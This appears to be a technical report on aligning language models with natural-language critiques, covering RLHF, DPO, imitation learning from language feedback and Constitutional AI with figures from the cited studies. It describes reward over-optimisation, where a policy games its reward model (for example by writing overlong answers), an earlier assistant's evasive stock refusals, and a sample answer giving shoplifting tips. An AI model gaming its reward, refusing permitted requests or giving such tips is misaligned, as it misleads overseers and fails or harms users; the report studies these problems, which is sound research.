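# Aligning language models through repeated natural-language feedback without a trained reward model

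## The feedback loop and what "no reward model" means

A large language model writes text by giving a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its first training, on text from the web, teaches it to continue documents. Answering people helpfully and truthfully is a different task, so developers then correct the model's behaviour, which this report calls alignment. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Developers then train the language model further to produce answers that score highly. Since 2022 researchers have also worked on correction through natural-language feedback, in which a person or a machine writes a critique of an answer, the language model revises the answer, and the revision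 changes how the model behaves later. Several of these methods are said to have no reward model, but the phrase means different things for different methods.

For example, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions summarised Reddit posts. In one post, a woman wrote that her boyfriend had invited her to spend Mother's Day with his parents. The model's summary mentioned the invitation and her worry about implying that she would one day become their daughter, and ended by asking whether this was too soon. One of the researchers wrote a critique that called the summary mostly correct but said it left out that the relationship was just starting and the couple had not talked about a future together. The critique added that the summary also omitted that she could not spend the day with her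 own mother, which was one reason for the invitation. The revised summary attributed her unease to the couple not having talked about the future and added that she could not be with her mother.

The revision dropped the closing question and did not connect the mother's absence with the invitation. Still, when the researchers asked the same model to improve the summary without a critique, it only added a capital letter and a comma.

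If a person had instead compared the first summary with the revision and marked the better one, the label would have recorded only that the revision was preferred. The reason might have been the added facts, the shorter length, or the use of "the original poster" instead of "me", and a model learning from the label would need many other comparisons to work out which. A preference label also can't identify a specific word to change, as the critique did in another example from the same paper, where the feedback was to remove "committed" because the post had not stressed it.

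*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the difference. The learner has to find a hidden chain of L correct reasoning steps, with S candidates for each step. The paper measures difficulty as roughly the longest run of attempts in which each new attempt can still reveal something unexpected about the reward, given the feedback on the earlier ones. The last column shows the formulas' values for five steps with ten candidates each, ignoring constant factors.

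| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows as | L = 5, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is correct (a reward) | S to the power L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct chain | constant | 1 |

The result holds only if the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers, the learner can tell when a hypothesis conflicts with the feedback, and the feedback is unbiased. If the feedback is random text, the difficulty is infinite. The advantage therefore depends on accurate critiques, and the theory does not establish whether a particular critic writes them.

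### RLHF and over-optimisation

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described the three-step version of RLHF that later work treats as standard. The paper applied it to GPT-3 with a team of 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers trained the model to make those answers more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
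2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, this time without human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable.

The reward model is usually based on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the answers' scores. A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

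In the last step the language model goes by the name of policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its goal as

maximise: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the reference's. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, averaged over answers drawn from the policy. If the reference gives two answers equal probability and the policy has moved to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.19. If they agree, it is zero. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference because the reward model is accurate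 only for answers like those it was trained on.

Lambert's continually revised textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), treats RLHF as one part of a longer training process. Developers now combine it with other methods, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

The characteristic failure of RLHF is over-optimisation. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so if training optimises against it hard enough, the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in an artificial setting because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised policies against the smaller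 models. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at d = a/b.

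Gao and colleagues offer two main explanations. Some of the score is noise, so selecting for high scores partly selects answers that were scored too high by chance. This makes the real gain smaller than the score indicates, but under simple assumptions about the noise it would not turn the gain into a loss. They think the decline comes mostly from answers that drift outside the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers longer than any reader wants. They had seen this happen in other experiments. Lambert distinguishes this problem from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may score well on new prompts too, but the score is the wrong measure of quality.

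More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If this relationship holds, doubling the gain when data are the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. A KL penalty did not solve the problem either in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. It worked like stopping the training early and brought no measurable gain in true quality at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

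Both of their explanations locate the trouble in a trained scorer and its errors. Hence the appeal of a method that has none.

### The loop, and where it keeps a change

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) presents the loop as an algorithm called imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). The policy summarises each document in a batch, and a person writes a critique of each summary. A second language model, the reviser, reads the document, the summary and the critique and writes several revisions, and a scoring function picks one. Supervised fine-tuning then makes the policy more likely to produce the chosen revision when given the document. The training examples contain neither the first summary nor the critique, so the policy learns to write the better summary at the first attempt. The updated policy then summarises the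 next batch.

Other methods share the first steps (answer, critique, revise) but differ in where they keep the result. The easiest place is the conversation. The critique stays in the model's input and influences later answers until the conversation ends or grows too long for the model to process. The learner that Xu and colleagues analyse works this way, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change.

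Feedback lasts longer when it is stored in a prompt. Developers commonly place instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation, and Lambert lists patching unwanted behaviour among its uses. A feedback loop can rewrite the system prompt after each batch of critiques. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) includes a method of this kind among its baselines. The change reaches every user, and people can read it and undo it by deleting the text.

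The third place is the weights, which feedback can reach through supervised fine-tuning on revisions or through distillation. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher by reducing the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at every position in an answer. Ordinary fine-tuning treats one token at each position as correct, while a teacher's probabilities also show which alternatives would have been nearly as good. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies probabilities at each position, so the student gets guidance on its own mistakes. Self-distillation uses the same model as teacher and student, but gives only the teacher extra information in its prompt, such as a critique. Training then moves into the weights what the model could already do with that information.

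Papers use "iterative" for two different processes. In the first, a model revises one answer several times, with a new critique each time. The last version may be much better than the first, but unless something stores the change, the next user gets the same model as before. In the second, the model goes through rounds, each a full pass of answering, receiving feedback and updating. Because each round starts from the updated model or prompt, only this process can show whether corrections accumulate.

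Repeating the process in rounds also keeps the feedback current, since critiques of an old model describe that model's faults. For RLHF, Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers cover the same total distance in k rounds instead of one, training a new reward model on fresh comparisons each time, the final true score is higher by an amount proportional to the logarithm of k. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, which nobody had tested. Ouyang and colleagues note that their second and third steps can be repeated indefinitely, but in practice most of their comparisons came from models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning.

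When humans write the critiques, each round of a loop like ILF takes more human work, because every new answer needs its own critique. A trained reward model can score any number of new answers without more human work. This is a strong reason to let a model write the critiques, but doing so makes the meaning of "no reward model" less clear.

### Four questions to ask of a method

A method can work without a reward model in one sense but not in another. Four questions distinguish these senses.

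1. Does the method train a model to score answers?
2. Does a prompted judge, meaning a general language model with a grading instruction and no training for the job, score answers or select among them?
3. Did the critic or the reviser itself go through earlier training with a reward model?
4. Does the method imply a reward mathematically?

Methods that use natural-language feedback may or may not train a scorer. In one group of experiments, Ye and Benton collect long written assessments from an expert, fine-tune a reward model to reproduce them, and then run reinforcement learning against it. This is RLHF with richer data. In another group, they keep the scorer's weights fixed and put rubrics or sample assessments in its prompt. They call the scorer a proxy reward model in both cases, but this report calls the second kind a prompted judge.

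A prompted judge can be easy to overlook because it may appear only as a selection step. In ILF, Scheurer and colleagues ask an instruction-tuned model whether a revision incorporates the critique and use the probability of "yes" as the score, averaged over five wordings of the question. They then keep the best of five revisions. Their pseudocode calls this scoring function a "reward model", although they trained no model for scoring. Selecting by this imperfect score is still a form of optimisation, but the amount matters. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n sampling, choosing the best of five shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of about 0.8, compared with about 6 for the best of a thousand. One such selection applies mild optimisation pressure, but many rounds, or reinforcement learning against the same judge, could apply much more. Xu and colleagues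 include a judge even in their theory. Their learner never observes the reward, but they assume that it can work out the reward implied by each hypothesis about the task, and they suggest using a prompted language model to do this.

The training history of the models involved is harder to establish. A critic trained with RLHF has already learned a reward model's standards, and its critiques can pass them on, including any bias toward length or flattery. Lambert observes that much fine-tuning today starts from released models that have already had substantial RLHF. The label "instruction-tuned" does not help much, since it covers both models trained only on example answers and models that have gone through all three steps. A loop that starts from an RLHF-trained model may train no reward model of its own and still depend on one. To rule out that dependence, an experiment has to use a starting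 model and a critic that were both trained without RLHF.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, is the best-known case of an implied reward. It uses the same comparisons as RLHF but skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the RLHF goal given above. For any reward r, the policy that best meets that goal has an exact form: take the reference probability of each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r gives

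r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt x

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Anyone can compute the remaining score from the policy's probabilities. DPO trains the policy directly, raising this score for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the policy implies an 80% chance that a person prefers the first when β is 1, but only a 53% chance when β is 0.1. This is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

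Every fine-tuned model has an implied reward if the log-ratio between it and its starting model counts as one, so it is more useful to ask whether the training objective itself comes from a reward. DPO's objective does, and so does ILF's, at least in theory. Scheurer and colleagues define their target as a distribution in which better answers, as scored by a reward function R, are exponentially more probable, and they derive fine-tuning on the best revision as an approximation to it. Distillation is a less obvious case. Lambert describes implementations that compute the gap between the teacher's and the student's log-probability for each token and use it in place of the reward signal in a reinforcement learning algorithm.

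An implicit reward is no safer than an explicit one. Aouad and colleagues describe post-training in general as learning a proxy for what users want, "either explicitly or implicitly", from limited data. They also cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall in quality under direct methods with no reward model.

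## Training on revisions guided by human critiques

The summary of the Mother's Day post comes from the first experiment with imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues wrote critiques of 100 machine-written summaries, generated 20 revisions of each summary, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on one revision per post. On 100 new posts, evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to those Reddit users had written for their own posts 51% of the time (with a standard error of 5 points), compared with 19% for GPT-3 without the fine-tuning. This was a large gain for 100 critiques, but the researchers both wrote the critiques and judged the final summaries.

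Scheurer and colleagues ran a follow-up study in 2023 with 31 hired annotators, 5,000 critiques and 698 test posts, and a companion study applied the method to computer code. The results date from the GPT-3 era, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models would achieve. The comparisons between critiques and other kinds of feedback are still useful, as is the direct test of repeated rounds.

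ILF needs a model that can revise text according to a critique. To test this ability, the researchers gave models sentences containing up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three specific ones without changing anything else. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.2% of the time, and the smallest about 1%. The researchers used only the largest models after that.

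### One round in practice

The 2023 study ran the ILF loop with FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. FeedME summarised Reddit posts in at most 48 tokens, wrote five revisions of each summary and acted as the prompted judge. Annotators described each summary's most important shortcoming, which was missing information in 77% of cases and a factual error in 16%.

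The algorithm as written fine-tunes the same model that produces the first summary. In practice, FeedME wrote the summaries and GPT-3 learned from the chosen revisions, because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for FeedME. Some of GPT-3's improvement could therefore come from imitating a model that was already better at following instructions, rather than from the critiques.

The judge was weak. Human evaluators preferred its choice to a randomly chosen revision 56% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points. Choosing the longest revision did better, at 65%, and two reward models trained on 5,000 human comparisons reached 63% and 62%. Since most critiques asked for missing information, the longer revisions may have been better. The evaluators may also have just preferred longer text, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

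The 2022 study had instead turned the critique and each revision into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picked the revision whose numbers were closest to the critique's. On the new data, this method did no better than chance. Scheurer and colleagues think it had worked earlier because their own critiques tended to describe the improved summary, while the hired annotators wrote in more varied ways.

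### Deriving the training objective

Scheurer and colleagues derive ILF from a description of the ideal policy. Let c be the post, x₀ the first summary, f the critique and x₁ the revision. The ideal policy writes a summary with probability

p*(x₁ | c) ∝ exp( β · R(x₁ | c) )

where R is a score for quality and ∝ means "proportional to". The coefficient β sets how strongly the target favours high scores. It works in the opposite direction from the β in RLHF, where a larger value holds the policy closer to the reference model.

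Training should bring the policy π close to this target, which means minimising KL(p* ‖ π), averaged over posts. Part of that divergence depends only on p*, and training cannot change it. What remains is

loss = − Σ p*(x₁ | c) · log π(x₁ | c)

with the sum running over all possible summaries. This is the loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on summaries drawn from p*. But nobody can draw from p*, because that would mean scoring every summary that could be written.

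Importance sampling gets around the problem. It draws samples from an easier distribution q and multiplies each one by p*/q to correct for the difference:

loss = − Σ q(x₁ | c) · [ p*(x₁ | c) / q(x₁ | c) ] · log π(x₁ | c)

In ILF, q is the distribution of revisions that the loop produces. The method works best when q is close to p*, and the critique is meant to bring it closer. The critique does not appear in the loss.

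To get from this formula to the algorithm, the researchers make several assumptions.

**Equal sampling probabilities.** Computing the weight p*/q requires q, the total probability of reaching a revision through every possible first summary and critique. The researchers reason that good human critiques make all the sampled revisions about equally good, so they assume that q is the same for each, which makes it cancel.

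The summary study replaces R(x₁ | c) with the judge's probability of answering "yes", which also depends on the earlier summary x₀ and the critique f. This assumes that, for a given post and revision, quality does not depend on the earlier summary or the critique, and that using the critique is equivalent to being a good summary. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), which combines the summary and code studies, states the independence assumption the other way round, but its equation requires the version given here.

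**A few samples in place of all summaries.** The researchers rescale the weights so that they sum to one over the revisions sampled for each post. If Rᵢ is the judge's score for revision i, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(β·Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·Rⱼ)

Suppose the judge scores two revisions at 0.8 and 0.6. Their weights are 55% and 45% when β is 1, and 88% and 12% when β is 10. Scheurer and colleagues let β go to infinity, which gives the top revision x₁* all the weight. Training then becomes fine-tuning on the best revision, with a loss of −log π(x₁* | c) for each post.

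The first assumption matters little when β is very large, because even a small difference in score then outweighs any difference in q. The small sample is a bigger approximation. At infinite β the target puts all its probability on the best summary that exists, while the algorithm takes the best of five. The infinite-β limit also weakens the researchers' claim that ILF has an advantage over reinforcement learning because it teaches a diverse set of good answers. A target with all its probability on the top score has no diversity unless answers tie, so any variety in the trained model's answers comes from the approximation.

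### The link to RLHF

Scheurer and colleagues connect ILF to RLHF through a result by Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution that represents what one believes before seeing the evidence, and updates it to a posterior. In RLHF the prior is the reference model and the reward plays the part of the evidence. The posterior is the same optimal policy from which DPO is derived:

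π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the first earns one more point of reward, the posterior gives the first answer 73% when β is 1 and 88% when β is 0.5. Inserting π* into the RLHF goal and rearranging gives

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

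Because β · log Z does not depend on the policy, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the distance to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference, which approximates an intractable posterior with the nearest tractable distribution. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses the result to explain where the KL penalty comes from, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it again for agents that take a series of actions. The result describes the optimum, and according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), RLHF approaches Bayesian inference as training converges.

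ILF can also be derived, using the same q and π, as a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical algorithm. The goal is to maximise the log-probability that the policy's summary is of high quality. Scheurer and colleagues replace this quantity with a lower bound that depends on both q and π, then improve the two in turn. First, people and the reviser turn the policy's summaries into better ones, which improves q. Then fine-tuning moves π toward q. Each round of ILF is one pass through these two steps.

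The textbook version of that algorithm, which computes the first step exactly, never makes its objective worse. ILF has no such guarantee. The researchers argue that the revision should be better because the first summary is already reasonable and the critique is informative. Only experiments can show whether the critique is informative, whether the reviser can use it, and whether the gains add up over several rounds.

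ILF and RLHF also differ in the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which penalises the policy for writing answers that the target makes improbable. ILF minimises KL(p* ‖ π), which penalises the policy for giving low probability to answers that the target makes probable. The target in ILF's main derivation contains no reference model, so nothing in the formula keeps the policy near its starting point. In the experiments, the policy stayed fairly close because a related model wrote the revisions, the judge chose among only five revisions, and training made one pass over the data. The second derivation includes the reviser's own probabilities, which act as a prior, so it fits the Bayesian reading better.

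### Results on summaries

Human evaluators ranked summaries from several methods against summaries the annotators had written. This was a harder standard than in 2022, since evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time. The table gives win rates against the annotators' summaries for models trained on 5,000 examples. Standard errors are 1.6 to 1.9 points, and a dash means the paper states no figure.

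| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME, no further training | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on FeedME's first summaries | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on chosen revisions (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3 trained to write a critique, then a revision | – | 26.1% |
| FeedME, reward model picks the best of 64 | – | 45.1% |
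| ILF, reward model picks the best of 64 | – | 50.8% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the evaluators saw different sets of competing summaries.

ILF beat FeedME by 8.8 points, but training GPT-3 on FeedME's uncorrected summaries, without any critique, accounted for 4.8 of them. That leaves about 4 points for the revisions. It is safer to call ILF and training on human summaries equal. Scheurer and colleagues emphasise that ILF did better, but its lead was 2.4 points in the first evaluation and 0.6 in the second.

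Even a tie is surprising, because the human summaries were much better than the revisions. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 could imitate the revisions more easily. Before this training, it already gave the revisions a higher probability than the human summaries.

The amount of data mattered. With 100 revisions, ILF scored 19.6%, the same as a model trained on 100 uncorrected summaries and below FeedME's 22.5%. This contradicts the 2022 result, in which 100 critiques were enough to overtake the instruction-following model. Scheurer and colleagues list several differences that could explain this, including who wrote the critiques, who judged the summaries, and how the judge picked revisions.

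Selecting summaries with a trained reward model worked better than ILF alone. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on 5,000 comparisons, and it predicted which of two summaries people preferred 73% of the time. When it picked the best of 64 FeedME summaries, the win rate against human summaries was 45.1%. Using it on summaries from the ILF model gave 50.8%, and this combination was the only method to match the human summaries. Adding the reward model to ILF raised the win rate by 14.8 points, while adding ILF to the reward model raised it by 5.7, so the critiques contributed something that the comparisons had missed.

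Best-of-64 sampling generates 64 summaries for every one it returns, whereas ILF generates only one. But critiques took longer to collect than comparisons. Annotators needed about 61 seconds for a comparison, 182 for a critique and 195 to write their own summary. At those rates, 5,000 critiques take about 250 hours and 5,000 comparisons about 85. For short summaries, then, writing a critique takes nearly as long as writing an ideal summary. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) later reported more efficient use of written feedback, with a method that matched PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on summarisation using 20% of the samples.

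Scheurer and colleagues also measured how far training had moved GPT-3, since over-optimisation tends to grow with that distance. ILF moved GPT-3 furthest, by a KL divergence of 1.10, compared with 0.83 for training on first summaries and 0.55 for training on human ones. They had expected ILF to cause a small change, because a model had written the revisions. They measured the divergence on text generated without a Reddit post as input, so it reflects a general shift in the model's writing. They did not test whether more training would have made the summaries worse.

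### How much the critiques contributed

A revision can be better than the original just because the model had a second try. To measure this effect, the researchers asked FeedME to improve its summaries of 500 separate posts without a critique. Evaluators preferred these revisions to the originals 59.4% of the time. The figure was 63.9% when FeedME received a critique and one of its five revisions was chosen at random, and 69.1% when the judge chose the revision. The full method thus exceeded an even split by 19 points, and about half of that gain came from the second try alone. The critique added 4.5 points and the selection 5.2, though the selection also depended on the critique because the judge checked each revision against it.

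The critiques helped fix the faults they named, but fixing one fault improved the evaluators' overall opinion only a little. Revisions written without a critique fixed the most important fault 30.8% of the time. This rose to 49.6% with the critique and to 57.4% with selection. Summaries that people wrote from scratch avoided the fault 74% of the time.

In the 2022 study, a second try without a critique brought no improvement (50.3%), while a second try with one reached 60.5%. The larger study had independent evaluators and more varied critiques, so its smaller estimate is probably closer to what critiques from ordinary annotators would add.

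These percentages are for revisions made before any training. The researchers did not fine-tune a model on revisions written without critiques, which would have been the most informative comparison. ILF's 4-point lead over training on first summaries could come partly or wholly from the improvement FeedME makes without critiques.

### Two and three rounds

The main results come from a single round. In an appendix, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether further rounds help, using 100 revisions per round.

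The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100 revisions of FeedME's summaries. The resulting model summarised 100 new posts, people critiqued those summaries, FeedME revised them, and the judge chose among the revisions. The researchers then trained the model further on the chosen revisions. For comparison, they took the same first-round model and trained it further on 100 revisions of FeedME's summaries of the same new posts. Each model was trained on 200 revisions in total. Evaluators preferred the model whose own summaries had been critiqued and revised 53.2% of the time.

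The researchers then ran a fairer test against a new baseline, trained as people normally would with this much data: on all the first-round revisions at once, with settings chosen for that amount. They trained GPT-3 this way on 200 and on 300 first-round revisions. They also tried a third approach, training GPT-3 from scratch on the pooled revisions from all rounds. All the win rates below have a standard error of 1.9 points.

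| Method | Compared with | 200 revisions | 300 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training continued in each round | Continued training on first-round revisions | 53.2% | – |
| Training continued in each round | GPT-3 trained on first-round revisions at once | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-3 retrained on all rounds pooled | GPT-3 trained on first-round revisions at once | 48.9% | 55.6% |

The middle row follows the ILF algorithm as described, and the extra rounds made no measurable difference there. Only the 55.6% result is clearly different from an even split.

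The researchers suggest that the pattern is due to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from earlier examples when it trains on new ones. On this account, the later revisions were better training data, but each round of training erased part of what the model had learned in previous rounds. Retraining from scratch on the pooled data avoids the problem because the model sees all the examples together. This explanation fits the results for 300 revisions, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not explain those for 200, where the retrained model also had the second-round revisions and did no better than the baseline.

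The training settings are another possible explanation. The two-round model used the settings chosen for 100 examples, including a learning-rate multiplier of 0.05, which controls how much each example changes the weights. Chen and colleagues report that the tuned values were 0.1 for 200 revisions and 0.2 for 300. With the smaller multiplier, the model may have learned less from each revision, rather than forgetting what it had learned. Scheurer and colleagues mention that the settings could have had a large effect.

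The starting point was also unfavourable, because ILF had scored below FeedME with only 100 revisions. The summaries that people critiqued in the second round were therefore probably no better than those in the first, and may have been worse. Repeated rounds are meant to help because each begins with a better model and people can critique the faults that remain, but the second round here probably did not begin with a better model. A proper test would start with enough data for the first round to succeed, and would have the retrained model write the next round's summaries. Scheurer and colleagues planned the second change. In the retrained runs, the critiqued summaries had come from the continuously trained models, so even the 55.6% result only approximates ILF with retraining.

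### The same method on code

ILF needed a judge for summaries because no program can check whether a summary is good. For code, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) replaced the judge with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right results. The score R is 1 if a program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. This version uses neither a trained reward model nor a prompted judge, but it still selects programs by a reward.

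The policy was CodeGen-Mono, an openly available model with 6.1 billion parameters, and the tasks came from a collection of 974 beginner Python problems. In one task, the program had to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added the first three numbers. A human critic pointed out that the program had to ignore zero and negative numbers, and the revision filtered them out before sorting.

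Chen and colleagues collected critiques only for tasks the model had failed in all 30 attempts. Keeping only the model's own programs that passed the tests would have produced no training data for these tasks, so the revisions filled that gap. Annotators chose a faulty program that looked easy to repair, wrote a critique, and made the smallest correction that passed the tests. This took 27 minutes on average.

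Before fine-tuning, CodeGen-Mono produced at least one working revision in ten attempts for only 13.8% of tasks when given a critique. This fell to 4.0% when the researchers shuffled the critiques so that each program came with one meant for another. Shuffling is a better control than leaving the critique out because it changes only the critique's relevance. The researchers then fine-tuned a second copy of the model to revise programs, using 44 human critiques and corrections. This copy produced working revisions for 61% of 128 other tasks, and these 78 programs became the training data for the policy.

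The table shows the results on 100 test tasks. The first column is the chance that a single program passes all the tests, and the second is the chance that at least one of ten does.

| Training data | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions from the collection | 22% | 63% |
| Corrections written by annotators | 33% | 68% |
| Revisions written by the trained reviser (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

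The gain of 10 points over the untrained model is large for 78 examples. The 3-point gain over human corrections is less certain, since there were only 100 test tasks and the paper gives no standard errors. Training on the reference solutions slightly lowered the success rate for single attempts, even though the solutions were correct. Chen and colleagues found that more of them were programs to which CodeGen-Mono assigned very low probability, and suggest that the model learns more easily from code similar to its own. Scheurer and colleagues explained the success of revised summaries in a similar way.

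Chen and colleagues count 122 pieces of feedback, 44 for the reviser and 78 for the policy. This omits the critiques people wrote for the 50 tasks on which the reviser failed, so the full count is 172 critiques, plus the 44 corrected programs. Using a ready-made reviser can remove the need for corrected programs. The trained policy passed 34% of the time with GPT-3.5 as the reviser and 32% with GPT-4, so the more capable reviser brought no advantage. The reviser CodeGen-Mono also did worse as critiques named more bugs, which suggests asking it to fix one bug at a time.

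The code experiments covered a single round. Chen and colleagues describe further rounds as promising but say they need more extensive tests. The main obstacle was the human work each round required. When an instruction-following version of GPT-3 wrote both the critiques and the revisions instead, the resulting policies passed only 19% and 25% of the time, no better than the untrained model. The researchers expected this gap to narrow as models improved. They also hope that feedback on how to improve an answer will reduce gaming, which their experiments did not examine.

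## Constitutional AI: critiques from written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic removed most of the human work that each round of ILF requires. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles about harmful content and had a language model use it to critique and revise its own answers.

In the first half of the method, a model learns from the revisions through supervised fine-tuning, and no model scores the answers. The second half is RLHF, except that a model rather than a person chooses the less harmful answer. This half trains a reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model, and produced the best results.

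Crowdworkers had compared the answers of Anthropic's earlier assistant for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and on sensitive topics they had tended to favour evasive ones. The assistant learned to give stock replies such as "I can't answer that", sometimes for the rest of a conversation. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would instead refuse a harmful request and explain why. They kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but used none for harmlessness.

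### One prompt through the supervised half

The process starts with a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness only, so it tends to comply with harmful requests. In one example, when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, a 52-billion-parameter model recommended going when the store was busy, taking small items such as candy and gum, and avoiding anything with a security tag.

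The program then draws one of the 16 principles at random. Each principle is a pair of instructions, one asking for a critique and one for a revision. Most are general, such as one that asks the model to remove anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". Others cover one kind of fault, such as gender bias, help with crime, or content unsuitable for young children. The model writes its critique, then its revision, and the program draws another principle for the next pass. The grocery store answer went through four passes.

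| Pass | Critique | Change in the revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer gives practical advice on committing a crime, and petty theft can harm poorer communities and store employees. | Advises against theft and suggests assistance programs or food banks |
| 2 | The answer is "perfect". | Adds that these can help with the cost of groceries |
| 3 | The answer should point out that theft is illegal and discourage it more strongly. | Adds that theft harms others, and asks the user not to commit a crime |
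| 4 | Frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children. | Drops the mention of the law and adds advice to behave ethically |

The first pass made nearly all the useful changes. The third critique was wrong, because the second revision already called stealing illegal. The fourth critique seems to come from the principle about children, although nothing in the prompt suggested that a child was asking. The fourth revision then removed what the third critique had called for. When each pass applies a different principle, later passes can change the answer in conflicting ways.

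The researchers trained on the original prompts paired with the revised answers, leaving out the critiques, as in ILF. They used 182,831 red-teaming prompts, which are designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335. With four revised answers per prompt, this gave about 731,000 training examples. To preserve helpfulness, the researchers also included two ordinary answers to each of 135,296 human-written prompts, which added about 271,000 examples. They then trained a model that had only been pretrained, making one pass over the combined data.

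The supervised half uses even less scoring than ILF, because no prompted judge picks the best revisions. It still depends indirectly on a reward model. The model that wrote the critiques, revisions and ordinary answers had been trained with RLHF, and the new model learned to imitate it. Bai and colleagues expected that a pretrained model with extensive prompting could replace the RLHF model, but they did not test this.

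The four passes also happen within a single round. The researchers did not have the fine-tuned model critique its own new answers and train on the results, so the supervised half provides little evidence about whether corrections accumulate over rounds.

### What the revisions and critiques achieved

Bai and colleagues scored the original answers and the revisions with preference models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell, partly because refusing a harmful request is by definition less helpful to the person making it. A third preference model, trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, gave higher scores after each revision.

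The gains from later revisions are doubtful. The researchers warn that preference model scores become less calibrated at high values, so a difference in score is less reliable for predicting how often people would prefer one answer to the other. In the samples they read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later improvements were harder to see. The scores also measure the revisions, not a model trained on them.

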